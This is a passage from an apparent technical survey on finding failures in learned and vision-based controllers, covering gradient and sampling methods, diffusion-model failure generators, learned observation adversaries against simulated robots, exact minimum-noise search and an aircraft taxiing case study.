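The main test was a model of a steam condenser under a recurrent neural controller. The disturbance was the steam flow, not an observation error, and could vary between 3.99 and 4.01. A run counted as a failure if the pressure left the range from 87 to 87.5 between the 30th and 35th second. Starting from a constant flow of 4, gradient search alone reduced the margin to failure from 0.206 to 0.0003 but didn't cause a failure. It also came close from two other starting points without causing one.

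They then combined the gradient search with two global methods, random sampling and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, which lets it leave a local optimum. The gradient search took over whenever random sampling went 50 samples without an improvement, or simulated annealing went 30. Each method had 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds.

| | Random | Annealing | Random + gradient | Annealing + gradient |
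|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a failure | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Average smallest margin | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average time in seconds | over 60 | over 60 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Average number of simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |

The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single system with a smooth controller and only one disturbance value at each moment. The failures were also small, with the pressure leaving its range by less than 0.002 on average. Yaghoubi and Fainekos didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning, and they searched for the smallest margin rather than the most likely failure. Their method, as presented, requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

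### Why one most likely sequence can mislead

A system may have several failure modes, which are separate groups of sequences that lead to failure in different ways. If the car in the three-step example also fails when it leaves the lane on the other side, two sequences tie as the most likely failure. A search returns one of them, and Φ(−β) gives 2.8 per cent when the true probability is 5.6 per cent. The error grows with the number of modes. Suppose a controller fails whenever any one of 50 independent readings is wrong by more than four standard deviations in a particular direction. The formula covers only one reading, so it gives one failure in about 31,600 runs, when the true rate is about one in 630.

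A tester who fixes only the failure the search returned may also believe the problem is solved. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) used ordinary gradient search on a drone formation and a power grid, alternating between searching for failures and improving the design until it handled every failure the search predicted. In 100,000 random tests, the improved designs still had a long tail of bad outcomes.

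The remedy is to draw many failures, each as often as it would occur among all failures. The target is the disturbance model restricted to failing runs:

p(w | failure) = p(w) / P(failure) if w causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody needs to know P(failure) in advance, because the sampling methods below compare only the relative probabilities of two sequences.

### Drawing many failures with gradients

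Dawson and Fan used the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. It changes the current sequence by a small step along the gradient of the log-density, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the result with a probability chosen so that the samples follow the target distribution. The gradient moves the sequence towards likely failures, and the noise allows it to leave one failure mode for another. Moving between widely separated modes is still difficult, so they ran several chains in parallel and could start with the disturbance model alone and shift gradually towards failures. Their target also gives more weight to severe outcomes, unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing.

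In Dawson and Fan's experiments, using gradients typically made runs two to three times as slow, but the sampler converged more than twice as fast as a version without gradients. These effects roughly cancel for small problems, but the advantage was greater for problems with more dimensions. Dawson and Fan also proved that if the system is smooth enough, the number of steps grows only as about the square of the number of disturbance values. However, the full bound contains the factor e^(40LR²), where L limits how sharply the gradient of the outcome can change and R is the radius of the region that may contain several modes. When L and R are both 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem describes how the effort grows but doesn't predict a practical running time.

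Gradients help less when the task involves cameras. Dawson and colleagues compared gradient methods with an adversary trained by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and judged each by how rarely the controllers failed after repair. Gradient methods did better than REINFORCE on tasks without cameras, but ordinary gradient search did no better on tasks with them, possibly because gradients are poor where objects hide one another. Their gradient-based sampler still did well with cameras because its accept-or-reject step discards many of the bad moves that result from poor gradients.

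Delecki and colleagues (2023) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which can take longer steps. It treats the sequence as a ball rolling over a landscape that is lowest where failures are most likely. The program gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to compute its path, and proposes the point it reaches as the next sample. A safe run has zero probability under the target distribution, so the gradient there would give no direction. To fix this, they allow near misses but penalise them by the squared miss distance divided by 2ε, with ε between 0.01 and 0.1.

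Some of the samples are then safe runs, which the tester has to discard. In the three-step example, about 56 per cent of the samples would be failures with ε = 0.1 and 83 per cent with ε = 0.01. A smaller ε wastes fewer samples but makes the landscape steeper and harder to cross.

The experiments compare the gradient-based method with plain random simulation and a sampler without gradients (particle Gibbs) on three systems. The first is a pendulum that a neural controller balances while random forces act on it. The second is a rule-based car at a pedestrian crossing, and the third is the lunar lander, with errors in its speed, rotation and altitude readings. Coverage here measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the space of disturbances the failures reach.

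| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Coverage | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With gradients | 98% | 0.75 | 22 |
| | Without gradients | 0.02% | 0.0002 | 27 |
| | Random simulation | 0.3% | 0.024 | 2 |
| Pedestrian crossing | With gradients | 78% | 0.020 | 40 |
| | Without gradients | 17% | 0.00001 | 40 |
| | Random simulation | 0.05% | 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
| Lunar lander | With gradients | 16% | 0.21 | 375 |
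| | Without gradients | 0.024% | 0.003 | 810 |
| | Random simulation | 0.003% | 0.00002 | 13 |

For the pendulum, the gradient method produced about 9,800 failures in 22 minutes, or roughly 7.4 per second. Random simulation produced about 30 in two minutes, or roughly 0.25 per second. The paper reports a smaller advantage, 8.0 per second against 1.2, but the 1.2 doesn't match its own totals for random simulation. Successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so the 9,800 failures contain less information than 9,800 independent ones would.

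In the pendulum results, failures to one side had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 and those to the other side −28.1. A search for only the most likely failure would therefore find the weaker side and miss the other. The lander needed an additional search, without gradients, to find a good starting point for each of its 30 chains.

### Diffusion models that generate failures

Diffusion models can generate many failures without a differentiable simulator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a new sample. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained one to generate whole sequences of disturbances for a requested miss distance. The model first learns from random runs, almost all of them safe. In each round, it generates sequences meant to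 come closer to failure, which are simulated, and it then trains on the closest ones so far. Training stops when enough of the sequences cause failures.

They compared this with adaptive stress testing, trained with PPO, and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure. None of the controllers in this test was a neural network, but in the two hardest cases the disturbances were observation errors. These cases were a lunar lander, with 400 disturbance values per run, and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, with 1,200. Each method had the same number of simulated runs, 100,000 in these two cases. Coverage here means the share of 1,000 real failures, found by plain random simulation, that have a generated failure close by. Density is higher when the generated failures lie where real ones are common.

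| System | Method | Share of runs that fail | Coverage | Density | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 7.2 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – | 0.7 |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 7.6 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 | 0.16 | 12.9 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.7 |

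Adaptive stress testing isn't designed for coverage, and the comparison leaves out the measure on which it should do well, the likelihood of the best failure each method found. Its result on the F-16 is more worrying because the failure rate of 41 per cent has a standard deviation of 49 points over five attempts, which is what two successful searches and three complete misses would produce.

Checking coverage takes a lot of computing time. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million random runs, so collecting enough real failures took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. This is practical for a benchmark but rarely for a new system, so testers usually can't tell whether a generator has missed a failure mode.

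The 2024 model works for one starting state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) adds the starting state as an input, so that one model can generate errors for many encounters between a rule-based car and another vehicle at an intersection. In the rarest of the four scenarios, plain simulation found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, while training the diffusion model took about 16 hours on one graphics card. If the printed figures are right, the errors had a standard deviation of 2.6 units, which is 65 times the lane width of 0.04 units. Wang and colleagues chose this value to get enough failures for a comparison, so the collision rates are poor estimates for a car with ordinary sensors.

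### Gradients or reinforcement learning

| | Reinforcement learning | Repeated linearisation | Sampling with gradients | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | ability to run the simulator; random seeds can be enough | derivatives or linear approximations of the whole loop | derivatives of the whole loop | ability to run the simulator with chosen disturbances |
| Simulated runs | thousands per start, or up to a million to train a policy | often tens, each slower than a normal run | thousands of samples, each needing several runs | 50,000 to 100,000 in the 2024 tests |
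| Result | one failure, or a policy for many starts | one failure and an estimated probability | many failures | many failures, with new ones cheap after training |
| Likely to miss | other failure modes | other modes, and failures behind a jump | modes far from every chain's start | modes absent from the early runs |

Unlike a fixed list of disturbances, a learned adversary observes the state at each step and can adapt if the run develops differently, for instance because other traffic behaves randomly. Gradient methods need every random influence in the simulator to be part of the list w, so that the same list always leads to the same run.

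For a camera-based controller in a photorealistic simulator, reinforcement learning or a diffusion model is usually the only option, but a tester can use gradients to improve a failure once the search has found one. In the taxiing tests of Julian and colleagues, the disturbance at each step is a single number, so the tester can estimate the gradient for a 26-step failure with only 26 extra runs, changing one number in each. The tester can then apply the linearisation formula starting from that failure, and is no longer limited to the few disturbance values available to the original search.

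## How close learned search comes to the worst case

A search returns the most damaging disturbances it has found, but worse ones may exist. To judge how much a search has missed, a tester can attack the same controller in other ways and see whether any does more damage. If the controller is small enough, the tester can also compute the true worst case and compare it with what the search found.

### A learned adversary on four simulated robots

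In 2021 Zhang and colleagues tested their adversary on controllers for Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant, the same four simulated robots that Sun and colleagues used. The adversary is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, the same size as the controllers, trained with PPO. Because the result depends on the training settings, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each controller and reported the one that reduced the controller's average reward the most.

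The learned search was compared with random noise and several earlier attacks. One follows the gradient of the critic's return estimate. Another, called snooping, trains a copy of the controller on recorded behaviour and computes its perturbations on the copy. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, trains a separate value estimate for the attack and follows that estimate's gradient. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

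| Robot | δ | No attack | Random noise | Critic gradient | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |

On Ant, with the same δ, random noise lowered the controller's score by 426 points and the learned adversary lowered it by 6,559, about 15 times as much. A tester who only added random noise would have found little wrong. The critic's gradient was also a poor guide to damaging disturbances, and on Walker and HalfCheetah it did less damage than random noise.

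### Retraining against the adversary

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far training can reduce the damage. One method adds a smoothness penalty, which grows with the largest change in the controller's actions that any perturbation within δ could cause. Another method, alternating training, switches between training the adversary against the current controller and training the controller against the current adversary. They tried alternating training with and without memory in the controller, and combined it with the smoothness penalty.

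For each method, the table shows the controller with median robustness out of 21 trained, because results vary a great deal from one training run to the next. It gives that controller's reward without an attack, then its lowest reward under any of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary | Smoothness penalty | Alternating | Alternating, with memory | Alternating, with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
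| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The combination did best on all four robots. On Ant, alternating training did little without the smoothness penalty. Memory alone didn't help either, since ordinary controllers with memory fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Training against a weak adversary can be harmful. A Hopper controller trained against the critic's gradient scored 291 under the strongest attack, less than the ordinary controller did.

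The learned adversary was not always the strongest of the six attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of robot and training method, and in five of them Robust Sarsa reduced the reward more than the learned adversary did. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, an optimal adversary would reduce the reward at least as much as any other attack with the same δ, so these results suggest that the search sometimes failed to find the worst case.

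### Computing the smallest noise that causes a failure

For a small controller that picks its command from a short list, an exact search can find the failure sequence with the smallest peak noise. It builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are commands. At each node, a verification solver computes the least observation noise that would make the controller issue each command. The command it would issue anyway requires no noise. A path's noise is the largest amount any of its steps requires, and the search always extends the path with the least noise until a path reaches a failure.

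Suppose a car drives for two steps, steering left or right at each, and leaves the road if it steers the same way twice. Without noise, it steers right and then left. The table gives the noise for each path as a percentage of the input range.

| Commands | Noise at step 1 | Noise at step 2 | Noise of the path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
| Right, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | failure |
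| Left, right | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | safe |
| Left, left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | failure |

The search first follows the undisturbed path to its safe end. Of the remaining branches, steering left at the first step needs the smallest disturbance, 0.6 per cent. A second left turn then needs only 0.3 per cent and leads to failure, so the search returns this failure without extending the path that needs 0.9 per cent.

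No failure needs less noise than the one the search returns. If one did, every step on its path would need less noise than the returned failure. The search extends all such paths first, so it would have found that failure earlier and stopped. For the same reason, a search that runs out of time still guarantees that no noise below the level it has reached can cause a failure.

The guarantee holds only if the controller chooses from a finite list of commands, because a continuous command would give each node infinitely many branches. It also applies only to the given starting state. Testers can repeat the search from many starting states, using Bayesian optimisation to predict from earlier results which to try next, but they may still miss the one where the controller is weakest. The solver has a tolerance, here 0.01 per cent of the range.

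The search also needs a cap on the length of the run, because a good controller can drive safely forever without noise, and the search would follow that path without end. The result is then the minimum noise that causes a failure in runs of that length, and a longer run might fail with less noise. The number of paths also grows exponentially with length. Over 15 steps, two possible commands at each step give 32,768 paths, and 16 give about 10¹⁸.

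If the simulator can run backwards, the search can start from a collision and look for a safe state that leads to it. This suits aircraft because there are far fewer collision states than safe starting states. Searching backwards also makes the cap unnecessary.

### The learned adversary against the true minimum

Cart Pole, a standard test in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, is small enough to compare learned search with exact search. The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues and two heuristic attacks each had 50 trials at various noise levels. The trials began from states where the exact search had found that the smallest disturbance that causes failure is 1.6 per cent of the input range. The two heuristics were the Strategic Attack, which perturbs the observation only when the controller strongly prefers one command, and the Critical Point Attack, which uses a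 model of the environment to choose a few consecutive steps to perturb.

| Method | Noise at first success | Noise at which every trial succeeded | Steps perturbed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% | as few as 6 |
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% | all |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% | about 8 |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% | about 8 |

The learned adversary first succeeded with only 3 per cent more noise than the true minimum, but it needed 56 per cent more to succeed reliably. Between those levels it missed the controller's failures in some trials, so a tester could have mistaken a vulnerable controller for a safe one. The heuristic attacks needed at least eight times the minimum, partly because they are designed to limit the number of steps disturbed rather than the size of the noise.

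An adversary that comes close to the minimum on Cart Pole may be far from it on Ant, because Cart Pole has four observed values and two commands, while Ant has 111 observed values and eight continuous motor commands.

### What the exact search showed about the controllers

The exact search can also find which inputs a controller is most sensitive to. One test used neural networks trained to imitate the advice table of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. When the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading could all be wrong, errors of 0.63 per cent of each input's range were enough to cause a near mid-air collision. When only one could be wrong, the networks were most sensitive to the bearing, and an error of about five degrees, or 1.4 per cent of its range, was enough. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore protect the bearing measurement first.

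Every failure in the four systems tested needed noise at more than one step. In collision avoidance and formation flying, most failures needed it at more than three-quarters of the steps, while in Cart Pole and a lunar lander most needed it at fewer than half. This is consistent with small errors adding up to a failure. But the search minimises the largest error, which favours spreading the noise over many steps, so a single much larger error might also have caused a failure.

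In Cart Pole and collision avoidance, the step that needed the most noise tended to be close to the failure. In formation flying and the lander, it was often near the start, so a tester who perturbs only the last few steps could miss the failures that need the least noise in those systems.

The Cart Pole and aircraft failures were both asymmetric. The Cart Pole failures tended to push the cart to the right, although the physics is the same in both directions, so the network had evidently learned to handle one direction better than the other.

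The formation-flying controller originally gave continuous commands. The exact search used a new version trained with four rudder and four throttle settings. This version failed with noise of 7.1 per cent, or less than 100 feet of position error. The same false observations brought the continuous controller close to the other aircraft but never caused a collision. This doesn't show that the continuous controller is safe, because nobody searched for noise that would make it fail.

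### Newer controllers and stronger adversaries

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, repeated the 2021 robot tests with the same δ, but with newer controllers and more attacks. Many of these controllers used soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO. The table gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any attack.

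| Robot | Ordinary PPO, 2021 | Ordinary SAC, 2025 | Most robust controller, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,297 / 3,212 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,027 / 4,647 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 5,543 / 3,196 |

The ordinary SAC controller for Hopper lost little performance under any attack, whereas the score of the one for Ant dropped to 996 under random noise alone. No one could have predicted either result from the 2021 scores. On Walker and Ant, the most robust controllers used only the smoothness penalty. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the most robust ones came from a new method by Nakanishi and colleagues, which computes the adversary from the controller's own value estimates and so needs no extra simulation to train one.

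Whether a controller appears robust can depend on the algorithm used to train the adversary. A Walker controller with the smoothness penalty scored 4,323 without an attack and 4,101 against a learned adversary trained with PPO, but only 293 against the same kind of adversary trained with SAC. On an ordinary Hopper controller, PPO produced the stronger adversary. The controller scored 871 against it and 2,828 against the SAC adversary. A tester should therefore train adversaries with more than one algorithm before calling a controller robust.

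In 9 of the 40 combinations of robot and controller that Nakanishi and colleagues tested, a gradient attack on a value estimate did more damage than any of the learned adversaries. Seven of these attacks used the SAC controller's own critic. The value estimates of a critic trained alongside an adversary reflect future disturbances, so its gradient is a much better guide than the critic gradients of 2021.

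*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also shows that no single adversary consistently does the most damage. On ordinary controllers, the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the director and actor of Sun and colleagues did the most on Walker and Ant. On Ant, the controller scored −3,107 points under Sun and colleagues' attack, compared with −1,398 under Zhang and colleagues'.

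Li and colleagues then measured how much training against the strongest adversary reduces a controller's reward when there is no attack. The retrained Ant controller lost only about 4 per cent of its reward under the worst attack, but without an attack it earned 1,709, compared with 5,381 for the ordinary controller. A controller that barely runs can therefore look very robust if robustness is measured by the share of reward it keeps. On the other robots, retraining reduced the reward without an attack by 32 to 72 per cent.

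Li and colleagues argue that this loss comes from the training and is avoidable. If the adversary can only present observations that have the same best action as the true state, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. But a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change improves, and training gets stuck on one. They therefore varied the adversary's strength during training, which improved rewards both with and without attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* similarly adapts the size of the perturbations while retraining a HalfCheetah controller.

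### Training a controller so that a solver can verify it

An attack can only show that the worst-case return is at least as bad as the one it found. Verification computes a return the controller cannot fall below. The true worst case lies between the two, and training can narrow the gap.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues train the controller on whole sets of observations. At each step, the program computes a set containing every command the controller could give for observations within δ of the true one. The training loss penalises the width of this set, so the controller learns to respond similarly to all these observations. This method works with continuous commands, unlike the exact search.

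In tests on navigation, a pendulum and two models of a quadrotor, solvers could verify these controllers for perturbations up to nine times as large as those they could verify for ordinarily trained controllers. Controllers trained against gradient attacks resisted those attacks, but their verified return was no better than that of ordinary controllers. This doesn't prove they would fail, because the set of commands computed during verification can include ones the controller would never issue, which makes the verified return too low.

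Verification also became easier. For the navigation task, one program needed 2 seconds instead of 423, and two others could verify only the new controller. However, the new controllers behaved more cautiously, and one quadrotor controller took longer to reach its goal. Wendl and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and their guarantees require the equations of the whole system. For robots such as Hopper, existing verification programs cannot compute a guaranteed return, so testers still depend on attacks.

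### Attacks learned from recordings of safe behaviour

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a separate measure, the safety cost, below a limit. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked such controllers without access to their networks and without trying out any inputs on them. Their attacker has 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task, and trains three models:

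1. A learner practises the task in the simulator and later serves as a stand-in for the real controller.
2. A scoring network learns to tell the states in the recordings from the states that the learner reaches.
3. A prediction network learns from the recordings which observation follows each action.

At each step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the stand-in choose an action whose predicted result is least like the recordings. It then gives the perturbed observation to the real controller. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and δ, the attack caused more safety violations than random noise did. In 7 of those 12, it also did better than attacks that used the controller's own critics.

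Recordings of another controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack, so keeping a controller's own recordings secret offers little protection.

This attack can still fall well short of the worst case. In one task, a drone has to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit for 300 steps. With δ = 0.1, the attack caused about 66 unsafe steps per run, while random noise caused about 129. When Fan and colleagues used the controller's own gradients instead of the stand-in's, the attack caused 267.

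Reward was a poor warning sign of safety failures. As δ rose from 0.05 to 0.2 in the drone task, the number of unsafe steps increased from about 9 to 256, but the reward also increased, from 829 to 964. An adversary trained only to lower the reward is not rewarded for finding such failures, so a tester who cares about safety should reward it for causing violations.

Robust training helped only sometimes. Controllers trained with random noise resisted random noise, but under the learned attack the drone's unsafe steps rose from 66 to 259. One form of smoothness penalty eliminated the unsafe steps but also cut the reward by about half. A wider safety margin also helped. In a task with a speed limit, simulated cars that had learned to drive more slowly had no violations at δ = 0.1, even when the attacker used their controllers' gradients.

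Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 5 runs with random noise or the 20 runs without an attack. They altered the numbers that the robot's software computes from each camera image, not the image itself, so the result doesn't show that anything in front of the camera could have the same effect.

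### An adversary that drives the car in front

A learned adversary can also reveal weaknesses without changing the controller's observations. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden trained an adversary to drive the car ahead of a neural controller on a simulated motorway. The controller tries to stay two seconds behind, and the adversary earns more reward as the gap shrinks. Limits on the adversary's speed and braking keep its driving plausible, and the following car is at fault in the collisions because it hits the adversary from behind.

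One of the two tested controllers had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated driving, and the imitation controller looked safer because its smallest gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other. Across 100,000 runs of up to five minutes, divided equally between the two, the adversary made the imitation controller collide 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning controller 16 times.

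The collisions in these totals are often repeats, because each adversary tended to settle on one manoeuvre. The manoeuvres that Kuutti and colleagues describe exploit the same flaw in the imitation controller, which keeps accelerating when the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the car ahead is already braking. The comparison with ordinary testing is also uneven. At the speeds used in training, the adversary needed an average of 563 runs, or about 47 hours of simulated driving, to cause the imitation controller's first collision. The other controller crashed 16 times, but only when the car ahead could go faster than in training.

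## What the failure sequences reveal

A failure sequence shows that a controller can fail, but not why. It may contain dozens of disturbances, only a few of which matter. To repair the controller, an engineer has to work out what the failures have in common and then check that removing this cause prevents them. Julian and colleagues carried out most of these steps in their 2020 taxiing study of a controller that steers by camera.

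### The taxiing experiment

The aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taxiing at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing took one picture per second.

A program shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels before the network received it. It cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduced the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divided them into 128 squares, one for each final pixel. For each square it averaged only the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels, so a thin painted line still showed up. It then shifted the brightness so that the picture's average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made pictures taken in different light more alike.

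The network had 32 hidden units. Eight filters, each applied to the left and right halves of the image, produced 16 of them, and the other 16 formed two layers of eight. The network had learned from labelled images to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline, d, in metres and its heading error, θ, in degrees. The rudder command was 0.015d + 0.008θ, so a heading error of 10 degrees added as much to the command as an offset of 5.3 metres.

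Julian and colleagues found no problem in ordinary tests. They ran 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and at most 1.02 metres, with a heading error below 2 degrees in all 400 runs.

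The adversary's task was to push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline before it had gone 200 metres along the taxiway. At each step it chose the size and direction of a push from a short list, and an inner optimiser found the pixel changes. There were three set-ups:

- tree search with the verification solver Marabou as the inner optimiser;
- deep Q-learning with Marabou;
- tree search with the best of 5,000 random perturbations, which took about as long to compute as Marabou's.

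Tree search started near the centreline and took 1 to 6 hours. Deep Q-learning trained on random starts from the same range as the ordinary tests and took 24 to 36 hours.

### What the adversary found

| Solver, with Marabou | Choices per step | Largest δ | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – |
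| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | −252.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 |

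With two choices, the adversary had to push left or right at full strength at every step. At δ = 0.020, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. It also stayed within 5 metres under random perturbations of up to 0.035, so a tester who relied on those would have missed a failure that Marabou's perturbations caused at 0.028.

At δ = 0.040, a constant push to the left took the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 seconds. At 0.035, where a constant push was too weak, the adversary steered the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the aircraft is right of the centreline, the controller steers left to correct, so the adversary's leftward push adds to the correction instead of opposing it. When the adversary had six choices, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline for 46 seconds before leaving the taxiway. It covered about 230 metres, more than the length of the test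 stretch, which was possible only because it was weaving.

At δ = 0.035, tree search with three, four or six choices per step missed the 21-step failure, although the two full-strength pushes that produce it were among the choices every time. That failure has a higher log-likelihood than the ones tree search found, with or without the constant term. If an undisturbed step scores zero, the 21-step failure scores −128.6 and the others score between −182 and −207. The figures for three choices imply a failure with 30 full pushes and five undisturbed steps, which is nine more pushes than in the 21-step failure.

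According to Julian and colleagues, a longer list of disturbances makes the search harder because it includes many weak ones, which seldom lead to a failure. To save time, the program also estimated the results of new rollouts by interpolating between rollouts it had computed in advance, which may have added to the difficulty.

Deep Q-learning did worse than tree search with two and four choices and better with six, but it didn't reach −147.9 either. Julian and colleagues conclude that deep Q-learning works better with longer lists of choices, although only the result for six choices supports this. All of these sequences make the controller fail in the simulator, and an engineer can learn from any of them.

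### From the images to a cause

For several steps of the 21-step failure, Julian and colleagues showed four pictures side by side: the camera image, its 8-by-16 version, the perturbed 8-by-16 version, and a reconstructed camera image that would shrink to the perturbed version. Many different camera images shrink to the same 128 values, so the researchers made the reconstruction by brightening or darkening the pixels of the original camera image.

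In the reconstructions, the painted lines along the edges of the taxiway were almost too dark to see. The solver chose the pixel changes that moved the rudder command furthest, so the network evidently used these lines to estimate the aircraft's position.

The pictures also showed that at steps 14 and 15 the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. The same δ changed the rudder command far more at these steps than at earlier ones, so Julian and colleagues suspected that the network was more vulnerable to disturbances when the aircraft was between dashes.

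To test this, they replayed the adversary's policy from other starting points along the taxiway, which changed where the aircraft crossed relative to the dashes. The aircraft that crossed in a gap between dashes reached the edge of the taxiway, and the others stayed on it.

The replay shows that the adversary's policy depends on where the aircraft crosses the centreline, and that the gaps predict where the policy succeeds. It doesn't show that the gaps are the cause, because a different starting point also changes the surface and the other markings in view. It also doesn't show that crossing at a dash is safe, because the search optimised the policy for one starting point, and a new search from another might find different timing that works there. At δ = 0.040 the adversary caused failure without the swing to the right, so a solid centreline might prevent one kind of failure and leave another.

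A more direct test would be to paint the missing dash into the simulated scene, change nothing else, and have Marabou compute new perturbations of the same size and direction. If the aircraft then stayed on the taxiway, the gap would be the cause of this failure. The replay didn't vary the edge lines, so the explanation about them needs a separate test, for example with brighter or wider lines.

### Failures on the same runway with ordinary images

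A controller can also fail on unperturbed images. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) looked for such failures in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, using the same aircraft, runway, speed and 10-metre limit but a different network, which reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure. It begins with every state in which the aircraft is off the runway, adds every state from which the controller's command leads into that set, and continues until it has covered the chosen length of time. The resulting set, the backward reachable tube, contains all the starting states that end in failure. Formally, each state x has a value

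V(x) = the smallest signed distance to the unsafe region during the run that starts at x,

and x belongs to the tube if V(x) is zero or less.

The calculation needs the controller's command only at the points of a grid. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore used X-Plane to render one image for each of 101 × 101 × 101 combinations of offset, distance along the runway and heading, about a million in all. The analysis took 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a complete run from each grid point would have taken 67.5 days, because every run needs a new series of images.

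The result is an approximation, not a proof, because a failure could lie between the grid points, which are 22 centimetres, 1.5 metres and about half a degree apart. The size of the grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For comparison, Chakraborty and Bansal computed the tube of a controller that is always given its exact position and heading. Any state that is unsafe only for the real controller is unsafe because of its vision.

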